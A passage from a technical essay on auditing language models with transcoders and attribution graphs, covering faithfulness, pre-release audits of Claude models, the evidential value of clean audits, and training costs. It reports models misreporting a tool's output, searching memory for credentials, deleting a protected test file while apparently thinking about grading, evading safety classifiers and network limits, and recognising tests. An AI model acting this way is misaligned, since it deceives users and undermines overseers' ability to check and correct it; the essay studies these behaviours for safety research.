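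The transcoder in this example covers only one layer, so the problem isn't limited to CLTs. Olah removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes the same way the original layer does. He doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match these responses perfectly, because superposition blurs them.

The RM-bias features could in principle have a similar defect. The fictional documents repeatedly mention the same few ideas together, so a single feature for the combination would reduce feature activity even if the model represented the ideas separately. The inhibition experiments don't rule this out, because inhibiting a combined feature would suppress all of its parts. There is no specific evidence that this happened. The SAE that Marks and colleagues used also contained RM-bias features, but it was trained on the same documents and also had to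 use few features, so it might have the same defect.

### Evidence from real models

If CLTs favour shortcuts in real models, their early layers should account for a disproportionate share of active features and of contributions to the output. The unfaithful-circuits study reports that they do. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders, otherwise trained the same way, had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, CLT features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contributions to the most likely next token, whereas with separate transcoders all layers contributed about equally.

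The researchers also compared two accounts of how Gemma 2 recites a common software licence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". In the graph from separate transcoders, features for selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers moderately suppressed these features, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", both in the original licence and in one they had made up.

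They found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb features. The CLT's graph connects the answer mostly to early features for individual words, which suggests that the model only memorised the text, whereas the other graph suggests that it uses general grammar with some memorised corrections. An auditor faces a similar question when deciding whether a model has an aim that applies in new situations or a collection of trained responses.

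The steering results favour the first account, but the researchers accept that they can't be sure. The model may use a lookup table for this licence, in which case the intermediate step is an artefact of the separate transcoders. Different groups also trained the two sets of transcoders for Gemma 2, so some of the differences may come from their size or training. A CLT is meant to replace long chains of repeated features with one, which is a legitimate reason for its early features to contribute more. A feature that the model preserves from layer 1 to layer 10 can look exactly like a shortcut past the layers in between.

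### What the faithfulness checks measured

The methods paper reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effect of removing a feature, which suggests that its graphs usually rank direct and nearby effects well. But the toy network shows that removing a feature can have the predicted effect even when the graph has the wrong path.

In another, more demanding check, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the residual stream in the same way in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Their normalised squared error was about 0.4.

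If the researchers divided the error by the squared size of the original model's change, the lowest possible error at a similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The reported error of 0.4 is only slightly higher, so one layer later the replacement model's change is about the right size and roughly in the right direction.

Agreement with the original model worsens from layer to layer. The direction of a disturbance drifts gradually, while its size can become very wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. In the original model, a larger stream also means a larger denominator, which dampens the disturbance. These measurements come from the 18-layer research model, where the similarity after just one layer was only about 0.6 to 0.8 across different starting layers and kinds of disturbance. There is no comparable figure for the hidden-objective model.

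Larger CLTs have lower reconstruction error, but the direction of their responses matched the model's slightly less well, and the size was also less accurate. So a developer could reduce the errors discussed earlier while making the graphs worse at predicting how the model responds to a change.

A goal that acts through several features usually spans many layers, and the replacement model is least reliable over such long spans. This mainly weakens confidence in the intermediate steps of the diagrams, such as the "concluding note" features between the RM-bias features and the extra verse. It doesn't undermine the main results on the hidden-objective model, because the researchers ran the inhibition experiments in the original model and measured its answers.

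### Separate transcoders and other replacements

Separate transcoders for each layer can't skip a layer as the toy CLT did, because each feature writes only to its own layer, and they recovered both steps in the toy network. The two kinds of transcoder performed much more similarly in the 18-layer model, where Ameisen and colleagues found that they reproduced the direction of responses to a disturbance about equally well. Separate transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the disturbance, but their errors then accumulated slightly faster.

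Per-layer transcoders produce longer graphs than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). On a prompt about capital cities, their average path was 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the CLT. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT's graph left this out, so it misrepresents the original model if the model does this too. But a long chain breaks if the transcoders have missed the feature for even one step, and an auditor then can't trace a goal back to its source.

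The two kinds also share some faults. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The joint review notes that graphs of addition instead show lookup features for particular combinations of numbers, and that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix. A model's attitude toward users or developers could also have a continuous structure, and a transcoder might break it into many narrow features that nobody recognises as parts of the same thing.

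The unfaithful-circuits study proposes changing the CLT. Its sparsity penalty could apply to each decoder vector separately, so that it no longer favors features that write to many layers. A commenter on an early version of the study tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 390, which would also save a lot of memory. Shortcuts within those five layers would still be possible.

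One could also build the replacement from the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only the strongest neurons in each layer and adds small learned corrections to make up for the rest. Its subtitle claims that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". The paper also argues that low reconstruction error isn't enough, and that disturbing the replacement should have the same effect as disturbing the original. A graph of neurons at least uses units that exist in the model, though many of them still mix several meanings. In the earlier tests by Ameisen and colleagues, graphs of thresholded neurons without learned corrections did worse than graphs from either kind of transcoder.

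Some researchers instead train models in which most weights are zero, so that small circuits are easy to isolate, but this doesn't guarantee that the circuits are faithful either. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports four lines of evidence that the method used to prune such models produces misleading circuits, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance.

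The most practical step for an auditor with a suspicious answer may be to trace it with both a CLT and separate transcoders. If the CLT shows a direct path and the separate transcoders show a path through an intermediate aim, the auditor can block what the earlier layer passes to the later one in the original model. If the answer stays the same, the intermediate step probably didn't matter. If it changes, the model needed that step and the CLT's shorter path was wrong.

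## Attribution graphs in audits before a model's release

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, includes attribution graphs of behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. The company was experimenting with graphs, activation oracles and sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features as practical tools for its alignment assessment.

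These graphs used weakly causal crosscoders, which are related to but different from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), so the error figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT don't apply to them.

### A tool result that the model changed

Automated auditing showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was deliberately misleading the user.

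Anthropic computed an attribution graph and found two competing paths. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result promoted 492. An "ends in 91" feature on the user's question promoted 491 and had the stronger effect, because the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the number came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

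Features for deception and mistakes became active only on the tokens after 491, too late to have caused the number. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, which describes activations in words, to the token after 491, and it described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. When they had the model write the user's next message, it wrote questions such as whether the output was really 491. Anthropic's account is that the earlier calculation supplied the number and that the model then internally represented its own report as misleading.

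The graph therefore changed the explanation of where the number came from, but it is weaker evidence about intent. A model that deliberately misreported the tool's output would also need to get the number from somewhere. The model attended more to its own answer than to the tool's, and because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it can't show whether a motive was the reason. The number, 491, is the right answer to the problem, and the report was false because the model said that answer came from the tool. To explain that claim, one would also want to trace the words that expressed it.

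Anthropic reports no intervention on this graph. An obvious one would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the question and see whether the model reports 492. A test without access to the internals would use a problem too hard for the model to solve before it calls the tool. If the model then accurately reported the tool's wrong results, that would support the graph's account of where the number came from, but it wouldn't settle the question of intent.

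### A wrong answer learned in training

The other graph concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, which the researchers noticed while reviewing training data. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres but wrote 48. It wrote complaints about this in capital letters and a suggestion that a demon had possessed it, then submitted 48.

Training had rewarded the model for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong. The researchers traced "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle applied to part of the problem statement described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results support the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which conflicted with its calculation.

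Again, Anthropic reports no intervention, and the graph mostly confirmed what the faulty answer key already suggested. The graph alone might also fit a quick miscalculation, since forgetting to halve in a triangle problem can double the answer. Changing the numbers in the problem would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model forgets to halve, it should give double the new area, whereas a memorised 48 should either stay the same or disappear.

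The 48 came from training, as did the hidden-objective model's target. But it applied to only one problem, and the model openly objected to it, so it resembles a trained habit more than a hidden goal.

### What the other methods add

The SAE for Opus 4.6 covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used its features to investigate a refusal without needing to trace any connections. The model had refused to help a user disguise test prompts so that another model wouldn't recognise them as tests. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's text, before the model began its answer. The researchers took this as evidence that the model really treated the request as harmful.

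The auditors had been concerned that the model's stated reason was a cover story. The model said the work would undermine safety evaluations, but the work was meant to improve them. The auditors found no new features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave this reason. That is mildly reassuring, but the SAE may have had no feature for this kind of excuse, or the excuse may have been represented in another layer.

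Activation oracles are more flexible because they don't need a feature for each concept. The version in the Opus 4.6 audit took the activations on one token and generated a 256-token explanation. An early version of the model replied in Russian to an English message about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. The oracle mentioned Russian starting at the word "next" in the message's first sentence, where an SAE feature for Russia also became active. This shows that the model inferred a language long before using it, but not which words led to the inference. Researchers could at least try to find those words with an attribution graph.

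The text an oracle writes can also be wrong. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called its version an activation verbalizer and warned that it may invent details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a version with a built-in check. One network turns an activation into a description, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. The description could still include some false statements, and it wouldn't show how the activation affected the answer.

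Anthropic's researchers used steering to test for causal effects. They recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was being tested, and used the difference between the activations as a direction to suppress. Suppressing one such direction in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. Steering with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects.

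Steering shows an effect on behaviour across many conversations, which a graph of one token can't do. But it doesn't show the steps in between, which matter here. The model may behave better because it thinks it is being tested or, much less worryingly, suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse.

### Larger searches in the Mythos Preview audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a long section on the model's internals. The investigations there used SAE features, verbalizers, steering, and directions that represent emotions or personality traits, rather than attribution graphs. In some cases the researchers also used gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would change the output. This is close to a single layer of an attribution graph. It ranks features by their effect but doesn't show what activated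 them or which later features carried the effect.

One investigation comes closer to searching for behaviour nobody has noticed. The researchers listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and found matching SAE features. They regularly measured these features on samples of training transcripts. The system flagged a transcript whenever a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

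This turned up a case in which the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files because of a bug in the training setup, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The behaviour was probably harmless, but the researchers worried about rewarding a model for something it represented as wrong.

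Such a search can cover far more text than anyone could trace with graphs, but it depends on the list of concepts. Although the researchers added features they had noticed in earlier investigations, nobody would have thought to include chocolate in recipes. The search might still have caught the hidden-objective model if its biased answers also activated a feature for manipulation or deception, but there is no guarantee that they would.

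Anthropic had used a less restricted search on Opus 4.6. The researchers compared versions of the model from different stages of training and examined the features whose activity had changed most. They found nothing particularly concerning, but the same comparison on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large increase in the activity of features for recognising tests. This method doesn't require a list of suspected motives. However, a hidden goal would still have to change a feature's activity enough to rank among the largest changes, and someone would have to recognise the goal from that feature.

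### Two results that complicate the interpretation of features

In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that suppressing the feature reduced this behaviour because the model no longer considered searching the memory. Strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model then tended to flag the task as unsafe and refuse.

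The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. At low strength, representing the action may make it more likely, while at high strength the negative judgement may outweigh that effect. Something similar might explain why Marks and colleagues sometimes made biased answers less likely by activating RM-bias features in the hidden-objective model, although nobody has reported testing this. This dependence on strength also limits what a graph can predict, because an edge measures a feature's contribution only at its current strength. A positive edge toward an action doesn't mean that activating the feature much more strongly would make the action more likely.

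The other result comes from a case in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its own code had broken, although the user had told it not to change any test files. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about 10 percent of tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests, though the model's own text never did. The SAE had features for rule-breaking but none that clearly represented an awareness of being graded. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

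If the verbalizer was right, an auditor using only the SAE would have missed the model's apparent reasoning about a grader. An attribution graph built from features with the same gap would also have omitted it or left it in the error nodes. The researchers didn't test whether this reasoning affected what the model did. A graph with a suitable feature, followed by an inhibition experiment, would be a good way to test this.

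### Explaining a behaviour and looking for one

Researchers found the misreported tool result and the triangle problem with other methods, then explained them with attribution graphs. Explaining a known behaviour is the easier use of a graph, because the researchers had a particular answer to trace and could compare a small number of explanations.

An auditor looking for a motive nobody has noticed has to choose what to trace without knowing which answers the motive affects. Even a perfect graph won't show a motive that has no effect on the traced token. For a production model, it probably makes more sense to find suspicious answers with feature monitoring or behavioural tests, then use graphs to explain some of them.

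Anthropic continued to examine models' internals in later audits. It reports that interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers analyses of internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is, where they serve as a check on the behavioural evidence.

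Such a check could help test claims about a model's aims. According to Anthropic, internal monitoring found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and always to complete the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal. That is plausible, since most such attempts probably do help with the task. But an attempt that helps with the task could also serve another goal, and an explanation of what caused it would be better evidence than its apparent purpose.

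### What finding nothing is worth

If the method often misses real hidden goals, an audit that finds none is only weak evidence that the model has none, as the earlier calculation with a 30 percent chance of detection showed.

If p is the probability before the audit, d is the chance of detection and there are no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With illustrative values of 10 percent for p and 25 percent for d, this gives 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 percent. Repeating the audit helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. The table also starts with p at 10 percent.

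| Chance of detecting a real goal | After one clean audit | After three independent clean audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

If each audit has a 25 percent chance of detecting a hidden goal, it would take nine independent clean audits to bring the probability of such a goal below 1 percent. Real audits are unlikely to be independent. If a goal is represented too weakly for one SAE to pick up, a second SAE on the same layer will probably miss it too, and so might a graph built from similar features. If all nine audits missed exactly the same goals, the probability would stay at 7.7 percent. Different kinds of methods should have fewer misses in common. In one small example, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading, for which the SAE had no clear feature.

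False alarms make a clean result less informative as well. If the method also flagged 15 percent of models that had no hidden goal, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden goal only to 8.9 percent.

Nobody has measured the chance that an attribution graph would reveal a hidden goal in a production model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, but that is not the chance of finding a hidden goal. An auditor would also have to trace an answer that the goal affected and recognise the goal in the graph, which makes detection less likely. Tracing several answers would make it more likely. Tests on planted behaviours can give a rough estimate of the chance of detection for other tools, but planted behaviours may be easier to find than unplanted ones.

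An attribution graph can help explain a behaviour only if the audit encounters it, and rare behaviours may not appear. Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 on about 2,400 automated investigations. If a hidden goal affected one conversation in 10,000, and these investigations triggered it as often as ordinary use does, the chance of it appearing in any of them would be only 21 percent.

Detection could be even less likely if the model recognises tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, saw no egregious misalignment in early versions of Opus 4.6 but found that the model often mentioned being evaluated. It gave no formal assessment and wrote that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. In the formula, d could be close to zero for a goal that the model pursues only when it doesn't suspect a test, and a clean result would then barely change the 10 percent.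 The UK government's AI Security Institute found no sabotage of research in three working days of testing, but warned that a model might sabotage work extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

Internal methods might help in these audits because a model could represent a goal even while it behaves well. The main RM-bias feature was active in conversations where it had no visible effect on the answer. An attribution graph is less suited to detecting such a goal than a simple list of active features, because pruning removes whatever has little influence on the traced word.

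Developers may want to use clean results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A drop from 10 to 7.7 percent fits the "very modest update" that Lindsey and colleagues would allow. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some reassuring verdicts in a later Anthropic audit are more confident than the methods warrant, partly because the evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model under test. Those models may agree because they share assumptions, in which case counting each of them as a separate clean audit would overstate the evidence.

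A graph that shows a harmless explanation can be more useful than one that shows nothing, depending on how often the same graph would appear if that explanation were wrong. In the tool example, suppose the researchers had thought deliberate deception 30 percent likely, and that the path from the earlier calculation would appear in 90 percent of innocent cases and 60 percent of deliberate ones. Finding the path would lower the chance of deception to about 22 percent. If the path appeared equally often in both, finding it would not change that chance, however clear the graph looked.

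## What a full audit of a production model would cost

Auditors can improve their chance of finding a hidden goal by tracing more answers, but each graph takes time to compute and read. They also need a transcoder trained for the model before they can trace anything. The compute needed for training depends mainly on the size of the model and the transcoder. The time needed to compute a graph depends mainly on the length of the text, and the total reading time depends mainly on the number of graphs.

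### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for two open Google models. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 hours. Both conversions to hours assume that the H100 performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, half its peak speed.

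A simple formula comes close to both figures:

operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × width × (1 + layers/2)

The width is how many numbers the model's residual stream holds for each token. Each feature has one encoder vector of that length and, because it writes to its own layer and all later ones, an average of about layers/2 decoder vectors. The CLT therefore has about features × width × (1 + layers/2) weights. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the CLT makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

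| Model | Layers | Width | Formula | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |

The 9B run costs about 18 times as much as the 2B run. Using more features and tokens accounts for a factor of 7.5, and the larger model for a factor of only about 2.4. Much of the cost therefore depends on how detailed a transcoder the developer wants.

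A real run can take much longer than the formula predicts. Draye and colleagues used their CLT-Forge library to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The CLT had 65,536 features per layer and was trained on 300 million tokens. The formula gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 19 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, about seven times the estimate.

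The GPUs may have spent much of that time waiting for data. When researchers divide a CLT's features among many GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their partial predictions for every layer at each step. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that each GPU therefore needs the network bandwidth of a single-layer transcoder multiplied by the number of layers in the model.

The formula also covers only one successful run. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that CLTs with JumpReLU need careful tuning and poor settings can leave many features permanently inactive, so a developer would probably pay for several trial runs first.

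Ameisen and colleagues don't report how much compute it took to train Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT. Their largest run used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens, and the product of those numbers is 32 times that in the 9B estimate. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken about 123,000 H100-hours. But Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions, so this is only an illustration.

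### The cost for a large model

Suppose a production model has 100 layers and a width of 12,000, and uses all of its weights for every token. A standard model of this shape has about 170 billion parameters. Assume also that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed. The smaller CLT in the table has as many features and training tokens as Haiku's, and the larger one has about three times as many of each.

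| | Smaller CLT | Larger CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 30 million | 100 million |
| Training tokens | 16 billion | 50 billion |
| Operations | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| H100-hours | 980,000 | 10.2 million |
| Cost | $2.0 million | $20 million |

For comparison, training the model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the smaller CLT would take about a sixth as much compute as training the model, and the larger one nearly twice as much. If the runs were as inefficient as the Llama run, both CLTs would take seven times more compute, though a large developer could probably train them more efficiently.

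Memory is also a problem, because the smaller CLT would have about 18 trillion weights, more than 100 times as many as the model. The joint review recommends storing each weight in 2 bytes and each of the two running averages that the training algorithm keeps for it in 4 bytes. At 10 bytes per weight, the CLT would need 184 terabytes, enough to fill about 2,300 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting anything else they have to store.

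None of this guarantees readable graphs. Halving the reconstruction error would take about 76 times as many features, going by the trend from small CLTs discussed earlier. Even with no extra tokens, that would raise the cost of the smaller CLT from $2 million to about $150 million.

### Computing the graphs

Building an attribution graph takes one backward pass for each active feature and each possible next token, so longer prompts, which have more active features, need more passes.

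If the large model had 235 active features per token, as Haiku did, a 100-token prompt would have 23,500. A backward pass that doesn't update any weights takes at most about two operations per parameter per token, or 3.4 × 10¹³ for the whole prompt. Running one pass for each feature would take 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is just under half an H100-hour, or about 90 cents. The actual cost should be lower, because the passes skip the MLPs and stop at the first relevant layer.

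Producing an attribution graph for a small model takes very little compute. Neuronpedia returns a graph for a user's own prompt in a few seconds. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Their library loads the transcoders' decoders from disk only when they are needed, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model.

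Suppose an AI agent working on a programming task produces a transcript of 100,000 tokens, including the files and tool results it read. That is 1,000 times as long as the short prompt, so there are 1,000 times as many active features, and each backward pass covers up to 1,000 times as many tokens. A complete graph for the last token would take about a million times as much computation, or 440,000 H100-hours ($890,000). The table of edges would grow by the same factor, from about 2 gigabytes to 2 petabytes.

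Auditors would have to settle for a partial graph that covers only the most influential nodes. Stopping after 7,500 nodes would reduce the cost to about $280 (140 H100-hours), but the software would then trace the inputs of only 0.03 percent of the transcript's 23.5 million active features. This may be enough if a few features mostly determine the answer. If the agent's action depends on many small cues spread through the files it read, the graph would miss most of them.

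Each token the agent writes also needs its own graph. If the agent deletes a file, a graph for the file's name wouldn't explain why the agent chose to delete a file, a choice it may have made several tokens earlier. Tracing 100 tokens of the transcript, with a separate 7,500-node graph for each, would cost up to $28,000.

Graphs of the same transcript can share some of this work. A language model computes each position only from the text up to that point, so the features on earlier tokens, and the edges into them, stay the same as the transcript gets longer. Software could compute those edges once and reuse them in every later graph. It would still have to recalculate each node's influence on the new token and prune the graph again, and someone would have to read the result.

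The joint review lists attribution graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open question. It isn't clear whether a few token positions would dominate such a graph or the computation would be spread over many.

### Reading the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Inhibition experiments can take longer. These times apply when the method works, which they estimate is for about a quarter of prompts.

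Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 graphs would take 167 hours. A full reading, at one to two hours per graph, would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about seven months to just over a year for one person working 1,800 hours a year. If only 250 of the graphs were informative, the full reading would take four to eight hours per informative graph, assuming people spend as long on the uninformative ones. They might well spend longer on those, since it isn't obvious when to give up.

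With a researcher's time at $100 an hour, an audit of the large model with the smaller CLT would cost:

| Part of the audit | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the CLT | 980,000 H100-hours | $2.0 million |
| Computing 1,000 graphs of 100-token prompts | 440 H100-hours | $900 |
| Reading 1,000 graphs | 1,000 to 2,000 hours | $100,000 to $200,000 |

Reading the graphs costs more than 100 times as much as computing them, but training costs at least ten times as much as reading. Reading would cost more than training only after 10,000 to 20,000 graphs.

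If a hidden goal affects one conversation in 10,000, an auditor would need a random sample of about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected conversation. At one to two hours per graph, reading one graph from each would take about 17 to 33 working years, and the graph from the affected conversation might still trace the wrong token or be uninformative. As long as people have to read the graphs, the only practical way to use them is therefore to choose suspicious answers first, as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4.6.

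### Does a new checkpoint need a new transcoder?

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep training the model after release. A CLT trained on one checkpoint learns to predict the outputs of that checkpoint's MLPs. If auditors reuse it on a later checkpoint, the local replacement model still matches the later checkpoint's output exactly, because the error nodes make up for whatever has changed. So a behaviour introduced by the further training could end up mostly in the error nodes, where auditors can't interpret it.

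How much this matters depends on how much the MLPs have changed. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with a version further trained to write long chains of thought. They replaced the further-trained version's MLPs with the original model's and kept everything else the same. The resulting hybrid's most likely next token differed from the further-trained version's on 28.5 percent of tokens. A perfect transcoder for the original MLPs, used without error nodes, would produce the same outputs as those MLPs, so its predictions would differ just as often.

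This was a large change, based on 800,000 examples, but a minor update might leave an old CLT usable. A developer could measure the old CLT's reconstruction error on the new checkpoint, preferably on conversations like those used in the further training. A large increase in error would show that the CLT is out of date, but a small increase would be less conclusive, because a goal that affects few ordinary conversations would barely change the average over them.

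For the hidden-objective model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a new CLT. Continuing to train the old one on the new checkpoint might be cheaper. If this took a tenth of the original tokens, each update of the smaller CLT would cost about $200,000 instead of $2 million. People would also need to recheck the old labels, because a feature's role can change, as the Llama replication of the hidden-objective model suggests.

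### Training a transcoder only on the change

Hu and colleagues' own solution is the transcoder adapter. It keeps the original MLP at each layer and trains a small transcoder T to supply the difference:

original MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ further-trained MLP(x)

They used 8,192 features in each of 28 layers and trained on about 380 million tokens. Each feature writes to only one layer, so the last factor in the cost formula is 2. The formula then gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two H100-hours. The total is higher because training an adapter also involves running the language models.

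The adapters needed far fewer active features than ordinary transcoders. With an average of 0.1 active features per layer, the adapted model's most likely next token differed from the further-trained model's on 13.6 percent of tokens. With ten per layer, the difference fell to 9.2 percent. Retraining the MLPs directly on the same data still left a difference of 8.5 percent, so most of the remaining gap probably came from the data.

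With so few features, graphs also take less compute to produce and less effort to read. The researchers traced words of hesitation, such as "wait", to about 5,600 features, 2.4 percent of the total. Removing these features cut answer length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the further-trained model itself also shortened its answers and lowered accuracy only slightly.

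An adapter could help an auditor who wants to know what one stage of training changed. If that stage rewarded the model for flattery, the auditor could look for flattery among a few hundred thousand features instead of 30 million. Many of those features would still be irrelevant. In one case where the purpose of the training was reasoning, a language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features and classed only 8.6 percent as related to reasoning, about 48 percent as general language, and 37 percent as subject knowledge.

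This way of saving money loses more of the information an audit needs than any other, because it leaves the original model's computation unexplained. If researchers trained an adapter only on the second stage of the hidden-objective model's training, it might have a feature that adds a verse to poems. But the concept of reward-model (RM) biases, which the model learned from documents in the first stage, could still be in the original MLPs. The auditor would then see a new habit but not the concept that connects it to the model's other habits.

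Comparing the finished model with a version saved before it was trained on the documents would avoid this problem, but researchers would need to know where the idea came from. In a production model, the idea could come from anywhere in the original training data, and there may be no suitable earlier checkpoint. An adapter would also miss a motive that fine-tuning built into the attention layers, because it models only changes in the MLPs.

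### Making full transcoders cheaper

Some ways to reduce computation lose little or nothing. Ordinary GPU code multiplies a CLT's decoder vectors by every feature's activation, even though nearly all activations are zero. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that skipping the zeros could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For the invented model, that is a factor of up to 50, which could bring the smaller CLT down from 980,000 H100-hours to about 20,000.

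They had not implemented this, but CLT-Forge includes a version that switches on when few enough features are active. For a CLT as wide as the Llama one, the sparse method becomes faster at about 100 active features. The Llama CLT fell below that number a third of the way through its training. However, the sparse method will reduce time by less than it reduces operations. The joint review found that the speed of the best sparse code depends almost entirely on how fast the GPU can fetch decoder vectors from memory.

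Another option is to train a separate transcoder for each layer. With the same total number of features, the last factor in the formula falls from 51 to 2 for the large model, and the smaller transcoder would take about 38,000 H100-hours. But separate transcoders need more features to work as well as CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found that with the same training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. Separate transcoders also produce longer graphs, which would take more time to read.

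The joint review also tested incremental CLTs, which share decoder weights between features and need no more operations than separate transcoders. On GPT-2, they performed about as well as separate transcoders of the same size. Adding a linear connection brought them close to ordinary CLTs, but the researchers were still investigating whether this result was significant.

Storage is also expensive. Storing the activations of Llama-1B on a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes, according to the joint review. The model has 16 layers, and each layer's MLP has 2,048 numbers for its input and 2,048 for its output, at 2 bytes per number. For the large model and 16 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 77 petabytes. Researchers can instead compute activations in small batches and discard them after use, but then they have to rerun the model whenever they need the same text again.

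CLT-Forge compresses the activations instead. Draye and colleagues report that this reduced storage for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The compression includes rounding each number to one of about 250 levels, which introduces an error of 12.5 percent. The levels are the same distance apart throughout a layer, so a few very large activations make the rounding coarse for all the others. If the largest value in a layer is 100, the levels are about 0.8 apart, and anything below 0.4 becomes zero. A weak motive could leave traces that small, so an auditor might prefer to pay for the extra storage.

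### Using transcoders that others have trained

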